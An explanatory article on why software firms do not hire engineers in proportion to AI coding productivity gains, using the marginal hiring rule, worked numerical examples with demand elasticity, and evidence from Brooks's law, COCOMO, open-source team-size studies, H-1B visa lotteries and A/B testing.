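# Marginal return on engineering headcount: why firms do not hire in proportion to AI productivity gains

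## How a firm decides how many engineers to employ

The marginal return on engineering headcount is what a firm gains by employing one more software engineer, compared with what that engineer costs. Economists use the same idea to explain how many workers of any kind a firm employs. It matters now in software because AI tools write a growing share of the code. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, and a tool that lets each of them finish more work should change how many developers firms want to employ.

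Firms have not hired engineers in proportion to AI productivity gains, and some have hired fewer than they planned, although there is an argument for hiring more. Mark Schwartz, an enterprise strategist at Amazon Web Services, argues in AWS's *AI Increased Productivity?* that firms should think about hiring more developers. Almost every business he has worked with has a list of valuable IT projects that it lacks the capacity to carry out. If AI lets a developer do more in an hour, each project costs less and yields a higher return, and some become worth doing for the first time. Each added developer would then bring in more profit than before. The explanation for the limited hiring starts with the difference between what a firm's engineers are worth on average and what the next one would be worth.

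### The hiring rule

OpenStax's economics text *The Theory of Labor Markets* has an example that shows the difference between the average and marginal revenue from workers. A firm sells its product for $4 a unit. The first worker adds four units, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, so they add $16, $12, $8 and $4 in revenue. If the wage is $8, the firm hires three workers, because a fourth would bring in $4 and cost $8. The three workers bring in $36, an average of $12 each. An owner who compared only that average with the wage would hire a fourth worker and lose $4 on the hire.

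The average return is the total value of the work divided by the number of workers, while the marginal return is the value that one more worker adds. In this case the marginal return shrinks with every hire, which economists call diminishing returns. OpenStax attributes this to the fixed stock of equipment that the workers share, but in software teams it has other causes.

The marginal value of an engineer is the income a firm with L engineers would gain in a year by employing one more, with everything else unchanged. The hiring rule is to add engineers as long as this value is above w, the yearly cost of an engineer, and to stop when the two are equal, because hiring beyond that point reduces profit.

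Everyone except the last person hired therefore brings in more than the firm pays them. OpenStax notes that the surplus pays for the capital and technology the workers use, and for the firm's profit. In a software company it also covers servers, the sales force and the years of development behind the existing product. A large surplus per engineer is thus normal in a healthy firm and is not evidence that the firm employs too few engineers.

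The textbook firm can sell any quantity at $4, but most software companies sell a distinctive product and must lower the price to sell more of it. Such a firm should value each extra worker by the change in its total revenue. When OpenStax reworks the example with revenue per extra unit falling from $4 to $1, the four workers add $16, $9, $4 and $1, so at a wage of $8 the firm hires two. The textbook also assumes that a firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. If attracting one more engineer means raising everybody's pay, that engineer costs the firm more than her own salary, and the firm hires fewer engineers.

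### One hundred engineers, four hundred features

A hypothetical firm employs 100 engineers, each costing $200,000 a year. Each engineer completes four features a year, where a feature is a finished change to the software that its users can use. The number of features the firm ships in a year, F, is therefore 400. The firm spends $20 million a year on engineers, or $50,000 per feature.

The firm's managers have ideas for far more than 400 features and rank them by value, meaning the total the firm expects to gain from a feature after paying for things like hosting and support. The figures below are invented, but their overall pattern is realistic.

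| Place in the ranking | Number of features | Average value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 40 | $500,000 | $20 million |
| 41 to 200 | 160 | $125,000 | $20 million |
| 201 to 400 | 200 | $60,000 | $12 million |
| All features shipped | 400 | $130,000 | $52 million |

Near the bottom of the table, each feature is worth $100 less than the one before it, and the 400th is worth exactly $50,000. The 100th engineer lets the firm ship features 397 to 400, which are together worth $200,600, just enough to cover the engineer's $200,000 cost. A 101st engineer would add features 401 to 404, worth $199,000 together, and leave the firm $1,000 worse off, so it stops hiring at 100.

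A firm that employs 101 engineers instead of 100 gains the four features at the end of the queue, whichever features the new engineer works on. Even if she works on the company's most valuable project, her colleagues would have built it without her.

The firm's engineers produce an average of $520,000 of value each, or $2.60 for every dollar spent on them, and the average feature is worth $130,000 and costs $50,000. These averages don't determine whether the firm should hire. The hiring rule can also be stated in terms of features. The firm should keep building until the next feature is worth only what it costs, which here is w/4. AI lowers that cost by letting each engineer finish more features, but the firm then also builds features worth less than $50,000, so headcount depends on how quickly feature values fall as the firm works down its list.

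Value can be much more concentrated in real firms than in the invented one, where the top tenth of features supplies 38 percent of it. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to some users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. A few of the changes tested had enormous effects compared with the rest, a pattern statisticians call fat tails. By one of the paper's calculations, quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the historical gains. The other 98 percent must then have been worth, on average, about a quarter of the overall average. An average can therefore be far above the value of a typical idea, though Bing is a mature product with a vast audience and its numbers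 may not carry over to a young company.

Daniel Rock, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, tried to measure the value of engineers directly, using LinkedIn records of more than 180 million positions. He described the preliminary results in an interview, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018). At American listed companies, one additional engineer was associated with about $854,000 more in market value. When he tried to isolate the causal effect of adding an engineer, he could not distinguish it from zero. "There isn't a lot of free money out there," he concluded. This is what the hiring rule would lead one to expect. A company's market value already reflects the salaries it will have to pay, so adding an engineer who is worth exactly what she costs should barely change it. But an effect too small or too noisy to detect is weaker evidence for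 the rule than a precise estimate of zero would be.

### What an engineer costs

The $200,000 in the example covers salary, health insurance, retirement contributions, bonuses and payroll taxes. The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the median at software publishers was $164,550, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages make up 69.2 percent of what private employers spend on professional staff, and paid leave, which an annual salary already includes, makes up another 9.3 percent. If the same shares apply to developers, the median developer costs an employer about $173,000 a year and the median developer at a software publisher about $210,000.

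The cost of an engineer, w, also includes equipment, software licences and management. If a firm needs another manager for every eight engineers it adds, w includes an eighth of a manager's cost. It excludes costs that would be the same without the new engineer, such as the lease on a half-empty office. A w of $200,000 is too low for a well-paid engineer at a large technology company, who also receives shares, but it is a reasonable round number for the rest of the industry.

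### Budgets and roadmaps

Few managers calculate the marginal value of an engineer. Most plan from a budget and a roadmap, which is the list of work the company means to finish in the coming year. *Headcount Planning When Compute Writes the Code* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes the usual method as "roadmap ambition divided by engineer output equals requisitions", where a requisition is an approved opening for a new hire. In its example, a roadmap of 400 features at four features per engineer requires 100 engineers. Finance then builds the budget around that number.

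That sum leaves out the value of each feature, which managers judge earlier, when they decide what goes on the roadmap. Schwartz describes companies as setting an implicit threshold for a project's return and leaving everything below it in the backlog, sometimes for years, until somebody deletes it. If a project at the threshold just repays its cost, the company is implicitly following the hiring rule. He adds that the process is rarely so smooth in practice. If planners leave the roadmap unchanged while output per engineer rises, the same sum yields fewer engineers, which is the opposite of what he advises.

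Ranking features is also hard. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a Microsoft employee's 2012 suggestion to display ad headlines differently on Bing. The change would take an engineer a few days, but program managers had hundreds of other ideas to consider and gave it low priority. Months later an engineer tried it, and it proved highly profitable. A firm can rank features only by the value it expects from them, so some below its cut-off will be better than many above it.

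Small errors in headcount cost a firm little. If the firm in the example employed 90 engineers instead of 100, it would save $2 million and lose its forty lowest-ranked features, worth about $2.08 million. With 110, it would spend $2 million more and gain about $1.92 million. Either error would cost it about $80,000, on a surplus of $32 million. Managers would have trouble noticing an error of ten engineers in either direction, which is one reason firms with similar products can have teams of quite different sizes.

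Economists once disputed whether firms follow the rule even roughly. In 1946 Richard Lester published the results of a questionnaire asking companies how they responded when labour became more expensive. According to *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997), they most often said that they looked for ways to be more efficient, and next most often that they brought in labour-saving equipment. Cutting output and employment, the response textbooks put first, came last. Lester thought the results cast doubt on the whole theory. Fritz Machlup replied that questionnaires were a poor guide to what firms do, and that the answers counted only against the simplest version of the theory, which assumes perfect competition and a short horizon. Most economists eventually kept the theory and refined it, though Mongin judges that no contribution to the debate was decisive.

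Machlup's best-known argument was an analogy with driving, which he returned to in *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup, 1967). A full theory of overtaking a truck would involve the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, but a real driver calculates none of it and simply "sizes up" the situation and goes. The theory still predicts that traffic will slow down in fog, though not whether a particular driver will. Machlup made the same claim for the theory of the firm. It predicts the direction in which a change in conditions will push a large number of firms, but not the size of the effect, and it offers only a rebuttable presumption about any one of them. It is fair to hold the hiring rule to this modest standard. The rule can help explain what happens to software jobs across thousands of employers, but it cannot show that a given company was wrong to freeze hiring.

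### From code to release

The example counts finished features, and finishing a feature takes more than writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Suppose customers want a button that exports a table to a spreadsheet. Someone describes the task in an issue, an entry on the team's shared list of work, and a developer takes it on. She works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so that her half-finished changes don't disturb anyone else's work. Every so often she records a group of related changes as a commit, with a short description, and she can undo it later.

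When the button works, she submits a pull request to tell her colleagues that the changes are ready for review. They read the code, perhaps ask her to alter it, and merge it into the main version. Finally, the team packages the merged work into a release, with a version number and a list of changes. Customers can't use the button until then, however much code the team has written for it.

AI tools enter this sequence at different places. Autocomplete tools suggest the next piece of code while the developer types, but she still decides what to write and does every later step. GitHub Copilot, in 2022, was the first of these to spread widely. Coding agents take a written instruction and do the work themselves. Synchronous agents, which spread from early 2025, edit files, run tests and try again while the developer watches and approves the changes. Claude Code and Cursor are often used this way.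 Asynchronous agents work alone, usually on a remote computer, and return a complete pull request. GitHub's version, introduced in May 2025, can be assigned an issue the way a colleague can. Demirer and colleagues point out that the line between the two kinds of agent has blurred, since developers use the same product either way depending on the size of the task.

In their account, even an asynchronous agent only takes work as far as the pull request, and people still review the work and manage the release. So there are two gains to measure. The coding gain, G, is the factor by which AI raises the code written per engineer. The output gain, A, is the factor by which it raises finished features per engineer, and is usually much smaller. The hiring rule depends on A, because the firm in the example earns nothing from code that never reaches a customer.

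## How much headcount should change when engineers become more productive

Suppose the output gain, A, is 1.5. Each engineer in the example firm now finishes six features a year instead of four and still costs $200,000, so the cost of a feature falls from $50,000 to $33,333. The firm could keep its roadmap of 400 features and employ 67 engineers. It could keep its 100 engineers and ship 600 features. Or it could raise headcount by half, in proportion to the gain, and ship 900. The most profitable choice depends on the value of the features ranked below the 400th, which the firm has not yet built.

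The 1.5 is an assumption about finished features. Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) that coding gains at 718 firms did not fully pass through to software output.

### From feature values to headcount

Economists often describe a declining ranking with a curve that has one number for its steepness. On this curve, when the firm already ships F features, the next one is worth

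c × F^(−1/η)

The constant c scales the value of every feature on a firm's list, and might be twice as large for a firm with twice as many customers. The demand elasticity, η (eta), is the percentage rise in the number of features worth building when the cost of a feature falls by one percent. When η is large, values decline slowly down the list, so a small cut in cost makes many more features worth building. If the 400th feature is worth $50,000, the 600th is worth about $40,800 when η is 2, $33,300 when η is 1 and $22,200 when η is 0.5.

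Each engineer finishes 4 × A features a year, so a firm with L engineers ships

F = 4 × A × L

The four is only the example's starting rate. Counting output in batches of four features shortens the equation to F = A × L.

One more engineer adds 4 × A features, each worth about as much as the next feature in the ranking. Her marginal value is therefore 4 × A × c × F^(−1/η), and the hiring rule is to add engineers until this equals w. Dividing both sides by 4 × A gives

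c × F^(−1/η) = w / (4 × A)

The left side is the value of the next feature and the right side is its cost. Solving for F gives

F = (4 × c × A / w)^η

If AI changes only A, F is proportional to A^η. Headcount L equals F/(4A), so it is proportional to A^(η−1).

When engineers become A times as productive, features become cheaper and the firm wants A^η times as many of them. Each engineer also finishes A times as many features, so the firm needs A^η / A = A^(η−1) times as many engineers. Headcount therefore rises when η is above 1, stays the same when η is 1, and falls when η is below 1. The number of features rises in all three cases.

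*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) derives the same result for makers of cotton cloth. In its model, customers value some uses of cloth, such as a first set of clothes, much more than others, such as draperies. Competition keeps the price of cloth at its labour cost, w/A, and customers buy cloth for every use worth more than that price. A one percent rise in A then changes employment by η − 1 percent.

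Energy economists use the same formula, with fuel in place of labour. A car that needs less fuel per kilometre makes driving cheaper, so people drive more and use up part of the saving. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) gives an example in which the distance people drive has an elasticity of 0.1, so a 10 percent improvement in fuel efficiency cuts petrol use by 9 percent. With an elasticity above 1, better engines would increase total petrol use, which energy economists call "backfire". The equivalent for a firm is hiring more engineers because each feature takes less of their time.

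The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that productivity gains can increase employment or wages "if demand for that output grows at equivalent or greater scale". If wages are fixed, though, equivalent growth in demand only keeps employment unchanged.

Headcount L grows in proportion to productivity A only if η − 1 equals 1, so η must be 2. The number of features then grows with the square of A, so a 50 percent gain in output per engineer must increase features shipped by 125 percent. When η is between 1 and 2, the firm hires, but headcount grows by a smaller percentage than productivity. At η = 1.5, the same 50 percent gain would lead the firm to add 22 engineers to its 100.

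### The example firm with AI

The table applies the formulas to the firm with 100 engineers. The last column shows what the 100th engineer would be worth if the firm kept its headcount at 100 and shipped 600 features.

| Demand elasticity (η) | Features the firm wants | Engineers the firm wants | Value of the 100th engineer if headcount stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 100 | $200,000 |
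| 0.5 | about 490 | about 82 | about $133,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 100 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 150 | about $245,000 |

When η is 0.5, the 100th engineer finishes six features a year worth about $22,200 each, or $133,000 in total, which is $67,000 less than she costs. As the firm reduces its headcount, it drops the least valuable features first, and the marginal value of an engineer returns to $200,000 at about 82 engineers. The firm still ships 22 percent more features than before AI, so releasing more with fewer engineers is not necessarily a sign of a problem. When η is 2, another engineer brings in about $45,000 more than she costs, and the firm hires until it has 150.

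A manager can check the result by counting unbuilt features instead of estimating an elasticity. The 100 engineers can now finish 200 more features. The firm needs all 100 engineers only if it has at least 200 unbuilt features worth between $33,333, the new cost per feature, and $50,000, the old cost. There are about 90 such features if η is 0.5 and 500 if η is 2.

The best headcount is sensitive to η near the threshold, but a firm loses little there by getting it wrong. The best headcount is 92 engineers at an elasticity of 0.8 and 108 at 1.2, and few firms know their own demand well enough to tell these elasticities apart. Before AI, the firm's features were worth $32 million more than its engineers cost. If it keeps 100 engineers, this surplus rises to about $38.7 million when η is 0.5, $40.1 million when η is 1 and $41.0 million when η is 2. Moving to the best headcount would add another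 $0.7 million, $0 and $1.0 million, respectively. The firm therefore gets most of the benefit from AI without hiring or dismissing anybody.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Wired that if engineers become three or four times more productive, his company would want to do "three or four times more stuff", as PC Gamer reported. This implies an η of 1, because output would grow exactly as fast as productivity. He was criticizing companies that replace engineers with AI, and his remark is a good argument against cutting staff, but on its own it gives no reason to hire.

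IDC's *From backlog to breakthrough* (2026) includes an example of the opposite position. Niel Nickolaisen, an adviser to IT executives, recounts a conversation with the chief information officer of a manufacturing company whose 24 software engineers build specialised applications for its own use. With AI tools, an application takes about one-sixth of the time and effort it used to. The chief executive suggested cutting five-sixths of the team, which would leave four people. That follows only if η is 0, meaning that the company wants no additional applications however cheap they become.

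Nickolaisen advised keeping all 24 people. The company had a backlog of two to three years, and the information officer guessed that the list would about double if applications took so much less work. This is good evidence that η is above 0, but it doesn't show that η is 1. A doubled list is four to six years of work at the old pace. At six times the pace, the team would finish it in eight to twelve months, apart from requests that arrived in the meantime. To keep 24 people busy after that, the company would need enough new ideas each year to build six times as much as it used to, and a backlog is a poor guide to whether it would have them.

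η matters more when A is large. In this case, raising η from 0.8 to 1.2 would increase the company's headcount from 17 engineers to 34. The true productivity gain is probably less than sixfold, because the same engineers also support the applications they have built.

### When the list gets thinner

Assuming a constant η is convenient, but η is unlikely to be constant for real lists. Suppose the $100 steps at the bottom of the example firm's ranking continue below the 400th feature. At the starting point η is 1.25, because a one percent cut in cost, $500, adds five features, or 1.25 percent of 400. Under the formula with a constant η, the firm would then hire about ten people when A reaches 1.5.

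Calculating from the list itself gives a different answer. At a cost of $33,333 per feature, the firm stops at about 567 features, which 94 engineers can finish. Headcount rises at first, but only to 101, when A is about 1.1. It returns to 100 when A is 1.25 and falls to 81 when A is 2. Each $100 step is proportionally larger for less valuable features, so η falls as the firm works down the list. A firm could therefore be right to hire after adopting its first AI tools and to reduce headcount after adopting later ones.

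Bessen proved that if the values of different uses follow any of several familiar statistical distributions, including the normal and the uniform, η is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low prices. As rising productivity lowers prices, employment in the industry therefore rises at first and later falls. In cotton textiles, output per worker grew nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century while consumption of cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. He estimates that η for cotton was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995.

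New uses can postpone the decline by adding valuable items to the list, and AI may make some kinds of software possible for the first time. These additions would make the list longer at every value (a higher c) and so raise headcount even where η is below 1. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, considers the same 50 percent gain as the example and expects it to add jobs because demand for software has been elastic for decades. He acknowledges that demand might become less elastic, as it did for cloth.

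### "Each engineer now returns more, so hire more"

In the AWS article, Mark Schwartz argues for hiring partly on the grounds that each dollar a company spends on its technologists now brings a higher return. In the example, the average return does rise, whatever η is. If the firm keeps 100 engineers, the average value of their work rises from $520,000 each to about $587,000 when η is 0.5, $601,000 when η is 1 and $610,000 when η is 2. An owner who went by these averages would hire in all three cases, but the value of the 100th engineer's work falls to $133,000 when η is 0.5, stays at $200,000 when η is 1 and rises only when η is 2, to $245,000.

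Schwartz is right that AI makes some of the backlog worth building for the first time, and that the firm should build it. But the firm's existing engineers can now finish 50 percent more work, so the newly worthwhile projects have to fill that capacity before the firm has a reason to hire. Schwartz infers more hiring from more worthwhile projects, but that follows only if η is above 1.

He makes an exception for companies that already have exactly the IT capacity they need, where he says cutting headcount makes most sense. He thinks this is unlikely because business managers so often complain that IT has no time for their projects. But those complaints would be just as common in a firm with the right number of engineers. The example firm had 100 engineers, the most profitable number, and still turned away every project worth less than $50,000, including many that somebody in the company wanted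 badly.

His stronger point is that companies put off work that never reaches the list, such as replacing outdated systems and fixing security weaknesses, because no department asks for it and the payoff is hard to calculate. If there is enough of this work and it is worth more than its new cost, η is higher than an estimate based on a company's official backlog. That could justify hiring, but only if somebody estimates what the work is worth.

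Nickolaisen offers a related argument for keeping staff, using the example of a concrete block factory that gains two hours of production a day on each line by shortening the time its machines stand idle between products. He says the extra blocks cost only their raw materials, since the staff are "already paid for". That is right for the current week, but a company sets its payroll again every year, and the salary of an engineer it could do without next year is a cost of whatever she would build. Nickolaisen adds that the extra blocks are profitable as long as the market wants them, so the case for keeping staff still depends on demand.

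### "If the firm had wanted more features, it would already have hired"

People usually make the second argument to justify cuts. They reason that a profitable software company could always have hired another engineer. Since it chose not to, they conclude that it already had all the features it wanted and should use AI to produce the same features with fewer people.

The first part is sound for a firm that follows the hiring rule. The example firm's decision to stop at 100 engineers shows that the 401st feature was worth less than $50,000, but not that it was worth less than $33,333. With the $100 steps, that feature is worth $49,900, so building it would have lost the firm $100 before AI and would earn it more than $16,500 afterwards. Cutting to 67 engineers would be right only if every unbuilt feature were worth less than $33,333, and the firm's past hiring shows only that each was worth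 less than $50,000.

P3 Adaptive, a small consulting firm that builds data dashboards, is a counterexample. In an essay published by Fortune (2026), the firm explains that it had employed no traditional software developers since its founding in 2013. A developer had a high salary, took a long time to become useful and could help with only a narrow set of problems, so the return "did not pencil out" until AI changed the calculation. The formula for L doesn't work for a firm with no engineers, since any multiple of zero is zero, but the hiring rule still applies. If a small company's most valuable feature is worth $40,000, it hires no engineers while a feature costs $50,000. With an A of 3, roughly the gain the essay assumes, a feature costs about $16,700, and one engineer pays for herself if the company has a dozen features worth more than that on average.

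The argument also depends on firms having hired until the next engineer would bring in only as much money as she cost. The programmer Dan Luu doubts that outsiders, at least, have any idea where that point is. In *I could do that in a weekend!*, a reply to people who think large software companies are absurdly overstaffed, he applies this hiring rule to the engineers who make a company's systems faster, and argues that it often justifies many more of them than people realise. He adds that engineers at almost any company can point to features that look trivial but would raise revenue by a percentage point or more.

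If managers make the same mistake, or a budget limits them, their firms will respond to AI differently from the firm in the table. Suppose the example firm had been limited to 80 engineers when 100 would have been best. With η at 0.5 and A at 1.5, the best number falls to 82. AI has removed nearly all of the shortage, so the firm has no reason to cut anyone or to hire many more people. This is one way to reconcile Schwartz's frustrated managers with the formulas.

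### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that a firm's rivals don't change. A company that gets AI first can ship features its competitors lack and take their customers, so its own demand looks very elastic. Raymond and Dillon (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that such gains come at other firms' expense and may not increase total jobs across the market. When rivals adopt the same tools and build the same features, each feature earns the firm less, which lowers c. Headcount is proportional to c^η, so at an η of 2, a 10 percent fall in c would reduce the number of engineers the firm wants from 150 to about 122.

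Raymond and Dillon also separate three effects of AI on a firm's demand for labour. More software production raises demand and higher productivity on existing tasks lowers it, and A^(η−1) combines these two effects. The third is a change in how the firm divides tasks between junior and senior staff and between different kinds of engineer. The formulas leave this effect out because all engineers are identical in them.

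They also assume that w stays fixed and that AI is free. Headcount is proportional to w^(−η), so a firm with an η of 2 is especially sensitive to the cost of engineers. If many firms want more engineers at once and pay rises by 10 percent, the firm would want 124 engineers instead of 150. A rise of about 22 percent would cancel the hiring. An AI bill of $20,000 a year for each engineer has the same effect as the 10 percent raise. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell make a similar point about energy, where the higher price of efficient equipment reduces the extra use that lower running costs would encourage.

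The most important assumption is that engineers are the only input. Features also take the time of designers, product managers and others, and AI may not speed them up. Suppose each feature needs $25,000 of their work in addition to $50,000 of engineering, and the 400th feature is worth $75,000. With A at 1.5, the engineering cost falls by a third, but the total cost falls by only 22 percent, to $58,333. When η is 2, the firm now wants about 660 features and 110 engineers, instead of the 900 and 150 given by the simple formula. When η is 1, it wants 86 engineers instead of 100. The firm would keep all 100 engineers if η were about 1.6, and would hire in proportion to A if η were about 3.2.

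In general, a small productivity gain increases headcount only if η exceeds 1 divided by the engineers' share of the cost of a feature. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the theoretical extreme in which workers depend so heavily on other inputs that a firm can hardly expand its output, so making them more productive reduces employment.

AI can also be a separate input that does whole jobs people would otherwise do. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire both AI workers and humans. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the formula for L predicts headcount growth, about 22 fewer people had jobs at the end of the simulation and unemployment was 7.2 percentage points higher. Most of the loss came from reduced hiring and the rest from layoffs. At an elasticity of 4, the displacement nearly vanished because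 firms grew enough to put the AI workers in new positions instead of existing ones. AI did about a third of the work at both elasticities. The numbers depend on how the simulation is built, but the threshold of 1 doesn't carry over to firms that can buy AI to do an engineer's whole job.

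## What one more engineer and one more feature add

The formulas assume that the hundredth engineer finishes as many features as the first, and that each additional feature is worth less than the last, along a smooth curve of known steepness. Researchers have studied what an extra person adds to a software team and what an extra feature adds to a product, mostly before AI coding tools existed. Their findings help show how fast an engineer's marginal value falls as a firm grows, and so how strongly headcount should respond to a higher A.

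### Keeping colleagues informed

Engineers on the same project need to know what the others are doing. If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, popularized this calculation in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

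Suppose each engineer in the example firm works 1,800 hours a year and spends two of them coordinating with each colleague. With 100 engineers, each spends 198 hours a year on coordination. A 101st engineer works 1,800 hours, spends 200 of them coordinating with the others, and takes two hours from each of the 100 people already there. She adds 1,400 hours of productive work, although the average engineer now does 1,600. At this rate, total output would peak at about 450 engineers.

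*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) summarises Brooks's law as the rule that adding people to a late project delays it further. Newcomers have to learn the code, and teaching them takes time from the engineers who were finishing it. The marginal return on an engineer can therefore be negative for some months and positive after that.

Companies avoid most of the pairs by dividing the work. If the 100 engineers form ten teams of ten, and one person from each team talks to the other teams, there are 495 pairs, a tenth of the original number. Brooks recommended "surgical teams", in which a few specialists write most of the code and everybody else supports them.

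COCOMO II, a model that Barry Boehm and colleagues developed in the 1990s to estimate the cost of software projects, puts a number on what remains. Its central equation is

effort = a × size^E

where effort is in months of one person's work and size is usually in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E is about 1.1 for a typical project, so a project twice the size needs 2^1.1, or about 2.14, times the work. A project ten times the size needs 12.6 times the work.

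Solving the equation for output shows that output is proportional to headcount to the power 1/1.1. Doubling the staff therefore raises output by 88 percent, and one more engineer adds about 91 percent of what the average engineer produces. If that held in the example firm, the average engineer would finish four features a year, but the 100th would add only 3.6. Those 3.6 features would be worth about $182,000, less than she costs, so the firm would do better to stop hiring at about 88 people.

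The exponent matters much less for the response to AI. If A rises to 1.5 and η is 2, the firm should increase headcount by 45 percent instead of 50, and hiring in full proportion to A requires an elasticity of 2.1 instead of 2. The firm still hires when the elasticity is above 1 and cuts when it is below 1. Coordination on this scale gives firms a good reason to be smaller than a simple average would suggest, but it can't explain why they hire so much less than in proportion to AI gains. The equation may also overstate the output a whole company loses to coordination, because it describes a single project and a firm can run many separate ones.

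### Do larger teams produce less per person?

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, compared team size with output in 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They counted the active developers and commits in each five-day period. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5. The effect varied widely among small groups and was weaker in large ones.

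Sornette and his co-authors offer two mechanisms for rising returns. Contributors may prompt one another, as when one person's change exposes a bug that somebody else fixes. Contributions are also extremely unequal, so a larger group is more likely to include someone extraordinarily productive. Neither mechanism gives an ordinary employer much reason to expect rising returns. A company that could recognise the extraordinary people would hire them first, and its returns would then fall with each hire. Volunteers also turn up when a project is busy, such as before a release, so a busy week can produce both more developers and more work per developer without either causing the other. Sornette and his co-authors also acknowledge that the projects they studied were successful.

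Nearly two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers and measured output by how many characters each change altered. In all 58, output per person fell as the team grew. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after a 1913 study of groups. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes how Scholtes's group traced who had edited whose code and found evidence that growing coordination work was one cause.

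Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two teams had studied different kinds of project. Of the 164 projects in Sornette's earlier study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, whereas Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman applied each team's method to the other team's projects and found that the difference in projects explained only part of the disagreement. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed rising returns, while with Scholtes's method, 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's list showed falling returns.

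The two methods were biased in opposite directions. Sornette's team had kept only statistically significant slopes, which removed many of the values near zero. Scholtes's team had included each project's earliest days, when a small group often uploads code it wrote beforehand and so looks very productive. Gut and Goldman corrected both problems, which narrowed the gap, but about 85 percent of projects still showed rising returns by one method and 37 percent by the other.

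Other evidence leans mildly towards falling returns. Gut and Goldman cite a review of 121 publications that found a slight negative effect of team size on productivity, and a review of 99 that found a moderate one. They also cite an analysis of industry projects that detected no effect in most cases. Two more studies of open-source projects found gains in teams of fewer than about 20 people but not in larger ones. Together, these findings suggest that output per engineer changes little with headcount in a firm that works in small teams. If so, a steep fall in the marginal value of an engineer has to come from the extra features being worth less.

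### Workers won by lottery

None of these studies can isolate the effect of employing one more engineer, because companies choose when to hire and usually do so when they are growing. The US lottery for H-1B visas provides a better test. An American employer normally needs one of these visas to bring in a foreign professional, and Congress limits the number issued each year. When applications exceed the limit, the government holds a lottery, so winning and losing firms should be alike on average apart from their luck. Many of the firms make software or other technology. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* attributes 65 percent of the demand for skilled foreign workers to the high-tech sector.

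Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched the H-1B visa lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years to companies' tax records and patents. Winning one additional visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers, so the typical winner ended up with slightly fewer staff than if it had lost. The extra visas had no significant effect on patents, and any effect was at most modest. Firms that employ H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than others, but Doran and his co-authors conclude that this is because those firms differ in other ways.

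The hiring rule predicts something close to this. If a firm can find a similar engineer locally for the same money, winning a visa changes neither the marginal value of an engineer nor w. The best headcount stays the same, so the visa holder crowds out exactly one other worker.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau records that link employers to their employees to follow winners and losers of the 2007 H-1B visa lottery, the first large one. The winners hired more college-educated immigrants, grew larger and were more likely to survive than the losers. A firm that grows because it was allowed one more worker probably had fewer people than it wanted, with the marginal value of another worker well above the wage w.

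The results probably differ partly because the studies cover different kinds of firms. A large company that loses a lottery can move the job abroad or recruit somebody else, and one position matters little among thousands. A start-up may have built its plans around the one specialist it applied for. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* supports this explanation, since it links lower chances of winning to lower survival rates among young firms in technology-intensive industries. The two studies also used different records and lotteries, and the earlier lotteries covered only the applications that arrived as the quota ran out.

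An AI output gain is like a win in the visa lottery in that the firm gets extra engineering capacity without having to recruit for it. Companies in the Doran study mostly used the extra capacity to replace other people. Those in the Mahajan study used it to grow, behaving more like the example firm when a budget limited it to 80 engineers. Both studies probably overstate what an ordinary extra engineer adds, because a visa worker is a specific person the company wanted enough to sponsor.

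### How often a feature helps

A feature's value is easier to measure than an engineer's, at least on a website with enough visitors to run A/B tests. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) reviewed the tests their team had helped run across the company's sites. About a third of the ideas improved the measure they were designed to improve, about a third made no detectable difference, and about a third made it worse. Teams are more likely to test ideas they doubt, which biases the success rate downwards. But at Amazon, where testing every new feature was common practice, fewer than half succeeded.

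People were also poor at guessing which ideas would succeed. Kohavi's team asked people at Microsoft to predict the results of eight tests, choosing each time between one version, the other version and no difference. The more than 200 who answered averaged 2.3 correct predictions, slightly worse than the 2.7 expected from random guessing, and none got six or more right.

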